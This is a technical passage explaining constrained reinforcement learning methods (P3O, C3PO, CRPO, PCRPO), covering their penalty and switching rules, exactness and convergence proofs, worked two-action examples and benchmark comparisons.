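−E[ min( r · A_R, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_R ) ] + κ · max(0, X(θ)),

where

X(θ) = E[ max( r · A_C, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_C ) ] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

The first term is the ordinary PPO loss. X(θ) estimates how much the new policy will exceed the limit, scaled by 1 − γ. It adds the predicted change in cost to the current policy π_k's excess. With several costs, the loss has one hinge term for each.

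The cost term takes a maximum so that clipping can only raise the estimate, just as the minimum in the reward term can only lower it. Suppose an action has a cost advantage of 0.8. If its probability ratio rises to 1.5, the maximum gives 1.2, with a gradient that pushes the probability back down. A minimum would give the clipped value of 0.96, which is constant and so has no gradient. If the ratio falls to 0.5, the maximum gives 0.64 instead of 0.4, because cutting the action's probability by more than 20 percent doesn't lower the estimate any further. Since the clipped estimate is never below the plain surrogate, the plain surrogate also meets the limit whenever X(θ) is zero or less.

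P3O applies the hinge to the average over the batch, not to each action separately. While X(θ) is negative, P3O is plain PPO, and even high-cost actions carry no penalty. Once X(θ) is positive, the gradient includes the cost term's gradient at its full weight κ.

Each round follows the PPO pattern, and the gradient steps end early if the KL divergence leaves a set range (up to 0.01 in the paper's experiments). P3O needs no multiplier update, line search or recovery step, and OmniSafe implements it by adding a cost loss to its PPO class.

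### Theorem 1, line by line

Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalty is exact for an idealized update that has no clipping and draws states from the new policy. Let F(θ) be the negative expected reward, G(θ) the expected cost minus the limit, and G⁺ = max(0, G). Let ν be the Lagrange multiplier at a solution θ* of the constrained problem. According to Theorem 1, if κ ≥ ν, minimizing F + κG⁺ has the same solutions as the constrained problem.

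The first half of the proof shows that θ* minimizes the penalized objective. For any θ,

F(θ) + κG⁺(θ) ≥ F(θ) + νG⁺(θ)

≥ F(θ) + νG(θ)

≥ F(θ*) + νG(θ*)

= F(θ*) + κG⁺(θ*).

The first line holds because κ is at least ν and G⁺ is never negative. The second holds because G⁺ is at least G. The third requires θ* to minimize the Lagrangian, F + νG, over all θ. The last line holds because G⁺(θ*) and νG(θ*) are both zero. G⁺(θ*) is zero because θ* is feasible, and νG(θ*) is zero because ν can be positive only if θ* is exactly at the constraint limit.

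The second half of the proof has to show that any minimizer θ′ of the penalized objective also solves the constrained problem. If θ′ is within the limit, the penalty is zero there and at every other feasible point, so no feasible point has a lower F. If θ′ is over the limit, the same chain of inequalities shows that the penalized objective at θ* is no greater than at θ′. This doesn't contradict the choice of θ′, contrary to the proof, because the two values could be equal. A contradiction needs a strict inequality, and the first line of the chain is strict only when κ > ν.

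In the two-action example with κ = ν = 2, the objective is flat above p = 0.25, so every p from 0.25 to 1 is optimal. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related, more general point that even the optimal multiplier may provide little information about the optimal policy.

A penalty factor κ just above ν is exact in theory but controls the excess cost weakly in practice, because no optimizer finds the minimum exactly. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) shows that if the penalized objective is within η of its best value, the cost exceeds the limit by at most η/(κ − ν). In the example with κ = 2.1, a policy at p = 0.35 is only 0.01 from the best value but exceeds the limit by 0.1. With κ = 3, a policy equally close to the best value can exceed the limit by at most 0.01.

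### When the Lagrangian condition holds

The third line of the proof is the hardest to justify. Zhang, Shen and colleagues derive it from the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, which θ* satisfies. Under those conditions, the Lagrangian has zero gradient at θ*, which guarantees that θ* is a global minimum in a convex problem but not in general.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the condition does hold over the set of all policies. They assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy keeps its cost return strictly below the limit. Their proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The reward and cost returns are both linear in these shares, and the possible shares form a convex set. Therefore, for any two policies, a third exists whose reward and cost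 returns are both weighted averages of theirs.

The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. A straight line with slope ν touches this curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere, so no policy can gain more than ν in reward for each unit of cost above d. This is the bound in the third line. In the two-action example, the curve is the straight line 1 + 2d. "Zero duality gap" means that the best Lagrangian bound on reward equals the best reward any feasible policy can earn.

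A network can represent only some policies, and the averaged policy may not be among them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the resulting gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They also point out that most networks in use do not meet this condition. A typical robot policy outputs the mean of a bell curve over actions, and sometimes its variance, so it cannot split its probability between two distinct manoeuvres.

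Suppose the agent in the example must take the same action every time, so p is either 0 or 1. Its best feasible policy is "slow", with reward 1. The Lagrangian bound is still 1.5, reached at ν = 2, so the gap is 0.5. At κ = 2.5, "fast" scores 3 − 2.5 · 0.75 = 1.125 and beats "slow", although κ is well above the multiplier. The hinge becomes exact only when κ exceeds 8/3, so a finite factor still works here, but Theorem 1 no longer gives its size.

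Later papers state the conditions more carefully. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), on supervised fine-tuning (further training of a model on example answers), requires both that the solution minimize the Lagrangian globally and that each penalty weight be strictly larger than its multiplier. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a hinge penalty is exact at a finite penalty factor for problems small enough to list every state, but does not use that result to analyze its neural-network algorithm.

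### What a large factor costs

These results might suggest choosing a huge κ to be safe. Theorem 2 gives a reason not to. The program has only states from the old policy, so it minimizes an approximation of the penalized objective. Applying Achiam and colleagues' bound on the shift in states to each term, Zhang, Shen and colleagues find that the approximation is off by at most

(1 + κm) · γ · ε_A · √(2δ) / (1 − γ),

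where m is the number of costs, δ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and ε_A is the largest average advantage in any state. For large κ, the error is of order κ√δ per cost. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and one cost, the bound is 56 · ε_A at κ = 3 and 294 · ε_A at κ = 20. Actual errors are probably far smaller, but an error in the cost surrogate does enter the loss multiplied by κ. Halving its effect by taking shorter steps requires a quarter of the KL divergence. So κ has to exceed a multiplier that nobody knows in advance, and every unit beyond that makes the update less accurate or slower.

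Sampling error has a similar effect. When the policy is exactly at its limit, the estimated excess is positive in roughly half of all batches, and each of those batches adds a cost gradient with weight κ. If κ is large, this gradient is much stronger than the reward gradient. Belouadah and colleagues warn that large penalty coefficients can amplify the variance of the gradient and make the agent overly conservative.

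Zhang, Shen and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. One multiplies it by a constant at every gradient step, up to a ceiling. The other, which they use with κ = 20, rescales the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling changes the threshold from ν to ν times the standard deviation of A_C divided by that of A_R. In the two-action example, the standard deviation of A_R is twice that of A_C, so the threshold falls from 2 to 1. If all rewards were ten times larger, ν would be 20 and the threshold would still be 1. This helps explain why a single κ can work for several tasks. The program must also divide the existing excess, (1 − γ)(J_C − d), by the standard deviation of A_C, or the penalty will switch on at the wrong cost.

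### How clipping hides a factor that is too small

Clipping removes the reward term's gradient once the policy has moved far enough, so a κ below the threshold can look sufficient for one update. In the example without rescaled advantages, suppose ε = 0.2 and the current policy is p = 0.2. The reward advantages are 1.6 for "fast" and −0.4 for "slow". As p rises, the term for "fast" contributes a slope of 1.6 until its ratio reaches 1.2, at p = 0.24. The term for "slow" contributes 0.4 until its ratio falls to 0.8, at p = 0.36. Without a penalty, the clipped reward objective therefore keeps increasing until p = 0.36.

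Unlike the reward term, the cost term takes a maximum, so neither of its parts goes flat as p rises, and X is exactly p − 0.25. With κ = 1, half the value needed for an exact penalty, the penalty adds a slope of −1 once p exceeds 0.25. By then the "fast" part of the reward term has gone flat and the reward slope is only 0.4, so the update stops at the limit, p = 0.25.

The next update starts from p = 0.25 with all ratios reset to 1. The reward slope is 2 again and the penalty slope is 1, so p rises until the term for "fast" goes flat at 0.30. The following two updates end at 0.36 and 0.43. Over many updates p approaches 1, where the unclipped penalized objective with κ = 1 has its maximum. Only κ above 2 keeps the policy at 0.25 from one update to the next. A test of whether κ is large enough therefore has to run for many updates at the limit, because a policy that satisfies the constraint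 when it first reaches the limit may violate it in later updates.

P3O also lowers the cost when the policy starts over the limit. Starting from p = 0.6, P3O with κ = 20 moves to 0.48, then 0.376 and 0.251, and reaches 0.25 in the fourth update. CPO needed a recovery step from the same point, which ended at 0.531. The maximum in P3O's cost term limits the size of its steps because it removes the incentive for large reductions. With κ = 3, the first update only reaches 0.52, where the cost term for "slow" becomes constant and the remaining penalty is too weak to outweigh the loss of reward.

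### AntCircle and PointGather

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on two simulated tasks with one cost each. AntCircle is a version of Achiam and colleagues' circle task with the four-legged robot. In PointGather, a point-shaped agent collects apples and should avoid bombs. Each bomb adds 1 to the cost and subtracts 1 from the reward, so even an agent trained without a cost limit has some incentive to avoid them. Every algorithm ran for ten million steps with five random seeds. The table gives average reward, with cost in brackets.

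| Task (cost limit) | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle (50) | 214.5 (57.7) | 189.8 (27.7) | 232.1 (34.5) | 253.9 (46.2) |
| PointGather (0.5) | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.49 (0.48) | 3.14 (0.51) | 4.57 (0.51) |

On AntCircle, P3O's reward was 18 percent higher than CPO's, 34 percent higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 9 percent higher than FOCOPS's. On PointGather, the gains were 47, 31 and 46 percent, respectively. The paper reports mostly lower percentages because it divides the differences by P3O's reward rather than by the baseline's.

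P3O's lead on PointGather is large compared with the 95 percent confidence intervals, and its average cost was only just above the limit. The AntCircle result is less clear, because the reward intervals of P3O and FOCOPS overlap and the two multiplier methods stayed well below the cost limit. FOCOPS had a cost of 34.5 against a limit of 50, whereas it ended at 49.9 in the FOCOPS paper's circle task with the same kind of robot. A better-tuned multiplier might have allowed a higher reward by bringing the cost closer to the limit. P3O did come closer to the limit without a multiplier to tune, which is a practical advantage.

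Two further experiments test the extension to several costs and several agents. A navigation task had separate limits on touching hazards (25) and pillars (20). When the loss included the hinge for only one cost, the agent kept that cost under its limit but failed to control the other. With both hinges, it met both limits by the end of training but earned less reward. In a task with three cooperating agents, P3O reduced collisions to the permitted level, and it worked better when the agents shared value networks that took all of their observations as input.

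### C3PO: a hinge that starts before the limit

P3O applies no penalty until the predicted cost reaches d, so the policy may head straight for the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that reaching the limit too early is harmful because the boundary of the feasible set is curved in the space of network weights, and the policy may settle at a poor local optimum or oscillate across the limit. Their method, C3PO, tries to follow the central path, which is the curve that a barrier method's solutions trace as the barrier gradually weakens.

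C3PO keeps P3O's loss but moves the corner of the hinge. Let b = d − J_C(π_k) be the unused part of the cost allowance, on the same scale as the surrogate. The penalty becomes

κ · max(0, clipped change in cost − min(b, w · b)),

with w between 0 and 1. If the policy is within its limit, b is positive and an update can use only the share w of the remaining allowance before the penalty begins. If the policy is over the limit, b is negative, the minimum is b itself, and the penalty is the same as P3O's. Setting w = 1 gives P3O everywhere.

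Milosevic and colleagues use w = 0.05. In the two-action example, an update from p = 0.2 can then reach only 0.2025 before the penalty starts. With a large enough κ, the distance to the limit shrinks by 5 percent per update, so it halves in about 14 updates. The policy approaches 0.25 from below without the permanent offset of a fixed barrier. The rule comes from an earlier trust-region method by the same researchers, which measured each step by x − log x − 1, where x is the share of the allowance left after the step. For steps that raise cost, capping this quantity is equivalent to fixing w, and w = 0.05 corresponds to a cap of about 0.0013.

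The exactness proof in the C3PO paper's appendix uses the strict condition κ > ν and covers problems that are convex, which again means convex in the policy and not in the network weights. In practice, the paper uses κ = 30 and changes the factor linearly during training. It compares C3PO with P3O and six other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and five seeds. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets.

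| Task | P3O | C3PO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,122 (21.2) | 3,043 (15.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,020 (27.0) | 2,458 (13.3) |
| Humanoid | 5,492 (4.2) | 5,389 (1.2) |
| Hopper | 1,633 (14.6) | 1,674 (9.9) |
| CarButton | 0.2 (40.9) | 2.3 (53.4) |
| PointGoal | 5.7 (17.1) | 23.8 (37.9) |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9 (13.1) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| PointPush | 0.7 (14.1) | 4.5 (20.2) |

The table in Milosevic and colleagues' paper only partly supports their conclusion that C3PO consistently gets more reward than earlier penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the limits. C3PO did far better than P3O on RacecarCircle, where P3O learned almost nothing, and it got more reward on PointPush while staying within the limit. On Ant and Humanoid it got slightly less reward than P3O. Its high reward on PointGoal came with a cost 52 percent above the limit, and each method exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks.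 Leaving room below the limit protects against small errors in the surrogate, but evidently not against all errors.

The same table also weakens the case that one κ suits every task. With its recommended settings, P3O earned a reward of 5.7 on PointGoal, where CPO earned 20.4 at a cost of 28.2. A version of the penalty with a smoothed corner and no adjustable factor exceeded the cost limit on five of the eight tasks.

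### Penalty theory in 2026

Wolf and colleagues compare the hinge with the squared penalty for a wider class of problems. They assume a zero duality gap and "hidden convexity", meaning the problem becomes convex after an invertible change of variables, such as the one from policies to shares of time. A hinge factor of 2ν + 2 is enough to bring both the reward and the excess cost within ε of their targets, however small ε is, while the squared penalty needs a factor that grows like 1/ε. For ν = 2 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give 6 for the hinge and about 1,335 for the squared penalty.

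The corner that makes the hinge exact also makes it harder to optimize. When the reward and cost functions are not smooth, Wolf and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε³ gradient evaluations with the hinge and 1/ε⁶ with the squared penalty. When the functions are smooth, the squared penalty preserves that smoothness and needs only about 1/ε². They therefore use the squared penalty in their reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains an agent to visit as many different situations as possible within a safety limit.

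In their grid-world experiments, raising the penalty factor from 0.005 to 100 increased the training time from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. Once the factor was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further had little effect on the final policy. This is more encouraging than Theorem 2, but their algorithm collects new data after each gradient step, whereas P3O takes many steps on the same batch, and the old states become misleading over those steps.

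An augmented Lagrangian combines a learned multiplier with a smooth penalty, which avoids both a corner in the penalty and a very large penalty factor. The factor can stay finite because the multiplier supplies the gradient needed at the constraint limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the latest policy in a method of this kind converges to the best feasible policy, whereas most earlier guarantees cover only a mixture of all the policies from training.

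## CRPO: switching between the reward gradient and the cost gradient

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) switches between reward steps and cost steps, so it has no multiplier to learn and no penalty factor to set. Because both kinds of step are unconstrained, any ordinary policy optimizer can perform them.

### The switching rule and its origins

Each iteration of CRPO first evaluates the current policy by estimating, for the reward and each cost, the long-run total that follows each action in each state. Averaging the cost estimates over the starting states and the policy's own actions gives an estimate of J_C without further interaction with the environment. If this estimate is at most d + η for every cost, where η is a small tolerance, CRPO adds the current policy to a list of candidates and takes one step to raise J_R. Otherwise, it picks any cost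 that exceeds this threshold and takes one step to lower it, ignoring the reward and the other costs. After T iterations, CRPO returns one candidate chosen uniformly at random.

A cost step in CRPO serves the same purpose as CPO's recovery step. However, CPO's normal steps also take cost into account, while CRPO's reward steps ignore cost, so a policy near the limit regularly exceeds the limit and needs cost steps to bring it back under.

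Xu and colleagues argue that switching avoids the lag of a learned multiplier, which can keep reducing the cost after it is already low enough. CRPO can also start from an infeasible policy.

The switching rule is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Mirror Descent and Convex Optimization Problems With Non-Smooth Inequality Constraints* (Bayandina, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a method for convex problems that Boris Polyak published in 1967. *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Lan and Zhou, 2016) adapted it to problems where only noisy samples of the objective and the constraint are available. The resulting method, cooperative stochastic approximation, returns a weighted average of the points that passed the constraint test. For convex problems, it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring both the objective and the constraint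 within ε of their targets, or 1/ε if both functions are strongly convex (curved at least as much as some parabola). Guanghui Lan also co-wrote the CRPO paper.

CRPO cannot return an average in the same way, because averaging the weights of two networks can produce a policy worse than either. Drawing one of the candidate policies at random avoids this problem. The expected reward and cost of the drawn policy are the averages over the candidates, which the proof bounds.

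*Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (Basu and Nandy, 2019) had already extended cooperative stochastic approximation to several constraints and closed gaps in its analysis, although Xu and colleagues also list the handling of several constraints as an advance on the earlier method. CRPO's main new contribution is a guarantee for reinforcement learning, where neither the reward nor the cost is convex in the policy's parameters.

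### The multiplier implied by the steps

The proofs for CRPO use natural gradient steps, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For a policy that stores one weight per state and action, a reward step adds α/(1 − γ) times the estimated long-run reward of each action to its weight, where α is the step size. A cost step subtracts the same multiple of the estimated long-run cost. In the two-action example with α = 0.1, a reward step therefore raises the log-odds of "fast" by 0.1 · (3 − 1) = 0.2, and a cost step lowers them by 0.1 · (1 − 0) = 0.1.

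Suppose η = 0.01 and the policy starts at the optimum, p = 0.25. It passes the test because 0.25 is below 0.26, so a reward step raises p to 0.289. This value fails, so a cost step lowers p to 0.269, which also fails. A second cost step returns p to 0.25, and the cycle repeats.

In this example, two cost steps follow each reward step, and the optimal multiplier is ν = 2. These numbers match because the weights return to their starting point over a full cycle, so the steps must cancel. If n_R reward steps with gradient g cancel n_C cost steps with gradient b, then g − (n_C/n_R) · b = 0, which is the condition for a constrained optimum with ν = n_C/n_R. CRPO never computes a multiplier, but one can calculate it from the numbers of cost and reward steps in the training log.

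Bayandina and colleagues prove a version of this for convex problems. They divide the total step size of all constraint steps by the total for all objective steps. The resulting multiplier approximately solves the dual problem, in the sense that the objective at the averaged point is within ε of the Lagrangian bound the multiplier gives. With several constraints, each has its own total and therefore its own multiplier. The same precision is unlikely with a neural network policy, but the ratio still gives a rough idea of how much the limit reduces the reward.

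Weighting by step size matters if the optimizer adjusts its step size. TRPO makes every step about equally long in KL divergence, so one cost step roughly undoes one reward step. The cost gradient in the example is half as large as the reward gradient, so TRPO uses twice the step size on it. The ratio of summed step sizes is therefore again about 2, whereas counting the steps without weighting them would give ν = 1.

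With a fixed step size, the policy is above the limit for about ν/(1 + ν) of training, or two thirds in the example. If all rewards were ten times larger, ν would be 20. One reward step would then raise p from 0.25 to 0.71, and bringing it back would take twenty cost steps, so 20 of every 21 policies would be above the limit. Although CRPO has no multiplier to tune, its behaviour during training therefore still depends on the scale of the reward.

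### The theorem for small problems

Xu and colleagues first analyze the tabular case, in which the policy has a separate weight for every state and action. Let π* be the best feasible policy. If the step size and the tolerance both shrink in proportion to 1/√T and the value estimates are accurate enough, then with high probability the reward gap J_R(π*) − E[J_R] and the violation E[J_C] − d of the returned policy are both at most a constant times

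√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 · √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and E averages over the random draw. Halving the errors takes four times as many iterations.

The proof follows D_t, the average KL divergence from the current policy to π* over the states that π* visits. A reward step at iteration t satisfies

α · (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t)) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + small terms,

and a cost step satisfies

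α · (J_C(π_t) − J_C(π*)) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + small terms.

A reward step moves the policy closer to π* whenever π* has a higher reward than the current policy, and a cost step does so whenever π* has a lower cost. This ignores small terms that come from the squared step size and from errors in the value estimates.

CRPO takes a cost step only if the estimated cost is above d + η, while π* costs at most d. Each cost step therefore reduces the divergence by at least αη, up to the small terms. Adding up all T iterations gives

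α · (sum of the candidates' reward gaps) + αη · (number of cost steps) ≤ B,

where B is the initial divergence D_0 plus the accumulated small terms. The theorem sets η just large enough that B is at most αηT/2.

If every step were a cost step, the left side would be αηT, which is more than B, so at least one policy must have passed the test. If the candidates' reward gaps add up to zero or less, the candidates are on average at least as good as π*, and the reward bound holds. If the gaps add up to more than zero, at most half the steps can be cost steps, so at least T/2 policies passed the test. Dividing the total gap by their number gives an average gap of order 1/√T. The bound on violation holds because every candidate passed the test, so its cost exceeds d by at most η plus the estimation error.

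The argument doesn't use a multiplier. Unlike the derivation of FOCOPS and the zero-duality-gap result, it also doesn't require a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

In the two-action example only a third of the policies pass, so the guarantee has to come from the case where the passing policies are as good as π*. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the passing policies in the cycle lie between p = 0.258 and p = 0.26. They all exceed the true limit of 0.25, and they earn slightly more than the optimal 1.5 because they use up the tolerance. The passing policies in the earlier cycle were at exactly 0.25 because of the longer step and the starting point. Keeping the returned policy under d itself requires testing against a lower threshold.

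The theorem's constants are also far from practical settings. For the two-action example at η = 0.01, they require tens of millions of iterations with a step size of about 0.0001.

CRPO needs about 1/ε² iterations to reach an error of ε. In the theorem, each iteration estimates the values from about as many steps of experience as there are iterations, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, show that about |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough if the algorithm can query a simulator at any state and action and the policy may exceed the limit by ε. This is no more than the same problem requires without a constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that can learn only by acting in the environment. At ε = 0.01,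 1/ε⁴ is 10,000 times as large as 1/ε².

CRPO's theorem allows a small violation of the constraint, and the problem is harder if no violation is allowed. Vaswani and colleagues prove that any algorithm then needs on the order of |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples, where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. If ζ = 10, forbidding violations then multiplies the number of samples needed by about 100.

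### Neural networks and the choice of optimizer

A second theorem covers a policy computed by a network with one hidden layer of m units. Both errors are again of order 1/√T, plus a term proportional to

1 / ((1 − γ)^2.5 · m^(1/8)),

up to a logarithm. This term reflects what a finite network cannot represent, and more training does not reduce it. Because of the exponent 1/8, halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for any network in use. The tolerance in the theorem also contains a term m/((1 − γ)√T), which means that a wider network needs more iterations.

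Xu and colleagues compare this result with an earlier primal-dual method that also used natural gradients. The reward gap shrinks at the same rate for both, but the bound on constraint violation shrinks like 1/√T for CRPO and like 1/T^(1/4) for the earlier method. These are upper bounds, so the difference may only mean that the analysis of the earlier method was looser.

Natural gradients use the Fisher matrix. In the tabular case the rescaled step has the simple form given above, but for a network the program has to approximate it, as TRPO does. Xu and colleagues used TRPO in their experiments. CRPO therefore removes the multiplier from constrained policy optimization but keeps the second-order computation. It becomes a first-order method only when paired with an optimizer such as PPO, which Xu and colleagues list as an option but do not analyze. They argue that the theorem carries over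 to TRPO because TRPO is a natural gradient method with an adaptive step size, but the proof assumes a fixed step. *SHAPO* (2026), which makes safe exploration more cautious about uncertainty in the policy, still uses CRPO with trust-region steps as one of its base algorithms.

PPO's longer updates make the policy swing more widely around the limit. In the two-action example with ε = 0.2 and enough passes over each batch, one reward update takes p from 0.25 to 0.40. A cost update brings it back to 0.28, which still fails the test, and the next one overshoots to 0.136. Natural gradient steps of 0.1, by comparison, kept p between 0.25 and 0.29. A first-order version of CRPO therefore needs short updates near the limit, for example by using the early stopping on KL divergence that many PPO implementations already have.

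### A safe output after unsafe training

CRPO's guarantee applies only to the policy it returns. In the natural gradient cycle, that policy has p = 0.25 and meets the limit exactly, but two thirds of the policies the agent runs in the cycle exceed the limit, and the average p is 0.27. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning on a factory floor incurs the cost of every policy it tries, including those that never become candidates. If training starts at p = 0.6, CRPO with α = 0.1 takes 15 cost steps before the first policy passes the constraint check.

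The guarantee on the returned policy's cost is stronger than it may appear, because each candidate has passed the test on its own. The primal-dual algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture of policies that meets the limit only on average. In the two-action example, it would mix "always slow" with "always fast".

The reward guarantee holds only on average over the candidates. If training starts at p = 0.1, 37 of the first 100 policies pass, but 6 of those come from the initial climb and earn as little as 1.2. A user would presumably prefer a late candidate to a random one, but the theorem does not cover that choice. For primal-dual methods, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy.

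All of this assumes that the cost estimate is accurate. Suppose the program estimates p = 0.289 by counting how often the agent goes fast in 100 episodes. About 30 percent of the time, the count will be 26 or lower, so the policy will pass the test, join the candidates and take another reward step even though it is well over the limit. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026), on training a shared model across many devices, identifies this noise in the switching decision as the main difficulty and proposes tracking the constraint across steps to reduce it. A learned multiplier is less sensitive to this noise because one bad estimate changes it only slightly, while in CRPO one bad estimate can make the whole step follow the wrong gradient.

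### Cartpole and Acrobot

In 2021, Xu and colleagues compared CRPO at η = 0.5 with a primal-dual method on two classic control problems, each with two added costs. They used TRPO for both methods and averaged the results over ten random seeds. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 time steps. It incurs one cost for entering any of five narrow zones of the track and another for letting the pole lean more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height and incurs costs for applying torque while a link swings in a prohibited direction.

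CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner than the primal-dual method's and then stayed almost exactly at them. The primal-dual method also ended with a feasible policy, but it sometimes enforced the constraints too strongly and sometimes too weakly, and it earned less reward. Its multiplier started at zero and had a best learning rate of 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot, so a user would have to tune that rate for each task. These results support the case for a method without a multiplier.

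The evidence has other weaknesses. Averaging over ten seeds smooths out oscillation because different runs cross the limit at different times. In a separate test on Acrobot, tolerances η from 0.5 to 10 gave nearly identical learning curves, so Xu and colleagues conclude that η needs little tuning. But an Acrobot episode can incur up to 500 units of each cost over its 500 steps, so even a tolerance of 10 was small. The experiments also did not compare CRPO with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, and neither task resembles the walking-robot tasks used to evaluate FOCOPS and P3O.

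### Later analyses and repairs

Several later papers apply switching to robust problems, in which the agent does not know the environment's transition probabilities exactly and must meet the limit in the worst case. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that multipliers are unreliable here because the duality gap is no longer zero. They report a gap of 21/22 in an example with two states. That figure cannot be right, because they compute it at a threshold of 1 and no policy in the example can get above 0.22. At a threshold of 0.11, which is attainable, their formulas give a best reward of 1.70 and a Lagrangian bound of 1.73. The gap is small but not zero, so the example still supports using a method that doesn't depend on duality.

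Ma and colleagues also criticize CRPO for oscillating near the limit and for not storing the best feasible policy it has found. Their method, RRPO, stores that policy and uses its reward as an additional threshold. In a grid world, CRPO learned a short path that became unsafe when the ground was slippery, while RRPO learned a longer, safe one. However, RRPO evaluated its policies under worst-case conditions and CRPO did not, so the experiment cannot show how much storing the best policy contributed.

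Public review showed that the first version of the theory for RRPO left out an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty. The corrected theory proves that the method gets within that distance of the optimum in about 1/ε² iterations, or 1/ε⁴ samples. The paper describes this iteration count as matching the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, but that bound is on the number of samples. The algorithm in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) also needs about 1/ε⁴ samples for a related problem, provided that some policy lies strictly within the limit.

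*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) casts more doubt on switching. Its algorithm switches to the constraint only when the violation exceeds the objective divided by a number λ. As λ grows, this rule approaches CRPO's, but the paper's bound on the distance from the optimum no longer holds in the limit. This suggests that a robust version of CRPO may lack such a bound, though a different analysis might prove one.

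Oscillation is the most common complaint about CRPO, and the simplest fix is a second, lower threshold. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) starts lowering the cost when the policy exceeds its limit and continues until the cost falls below the lower threshold. In the two-action example, adding a lower threshold of 0.2 to the natural gradient cycle makes p run through 0.198, 0.232, 0.269, 0.25, 0.232 and 0.214. Only one policy in six is above the limit, compared with two in three before. There are still two cost steps for every reward step, as there must be, but the average p falls from 0.27 to 0.23. The agent violates the limit less often but gives up some reward during training, and each step still targets only one of the two objectives. *SB-TRPO* (2025) cites this back-and-forth as the reason later methods combine the reward and cost gradients near the limit.

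## PCRPO and ESPO: combining the two gradients near the cost limit

Near the cost limit, each CRPO step often undoes part of the previous one. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The reward gradient g_R is (2, 0), and the negative cost gradient g_C, which is the direction that lowers cost fastest, is (−1, 1). For a small step of size α along a direction v, reward rises by about α times the dot product v · g_R, and cost falls by about α times v · g_C. A reward step along g_R therefore raises reward by 4α and cost by 2α. A cost step along g_C lowers both by 2α. After one step of each kind, a policy that started just below the limit has crossed it and returned to its original cost, with reward up by 2α.

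The gradients conflict when g_R · g_C is negative, so that the angle θ between them is more than 90 degrees. Here θ is 135 degrees. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces PCRPO (projection constraint-rectified policy optimization), which uses both gradients in the same step when the policy is close to the limit.

### The band and the combined step

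PCRPO replaces CRPO's single threshold with a band of costs from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ is at most zero and h⁺ at least zero. Below the band it takes a reward step, and above the band a cost step. Inside the band it computes both gradients and checks the angle between them. If the angle is 90 degrees or less, it moves along the weighted sum

½ g_R + ½ g_C,

which improves both objectives. If the angle is larger, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other,

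g_R⁺ = g_R − (g_R · g_C / |g_C|²) · g_C  and  g_C⁺ = g_C − (g_C · g_R / |g_R|²) · g_R,

and then moves along ½ g_R⁺ + ½ g_C⁺. Other weights are possible, but the paper's analysis and algorithm use one half.

In the two-parameter case, the projections are g_R⁺ = (1, 1) and g_C⁺ = (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 1). A step along this average raises reward by α and lowers cost by 0.5α. Two such steps gain as much reward as CRPO's pair of steps and also reduce the cost, without going over the limit on the way.

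Both projections are needed. The plain average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5), raises reward at the same rate but leaves the cost unchanged. Projecting only g_C gives (1, 0.5), which raises the cost. Gu, Sel and colleagues tested projecting only g_C on a task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up, and PCRPO did better on both reward and cost.

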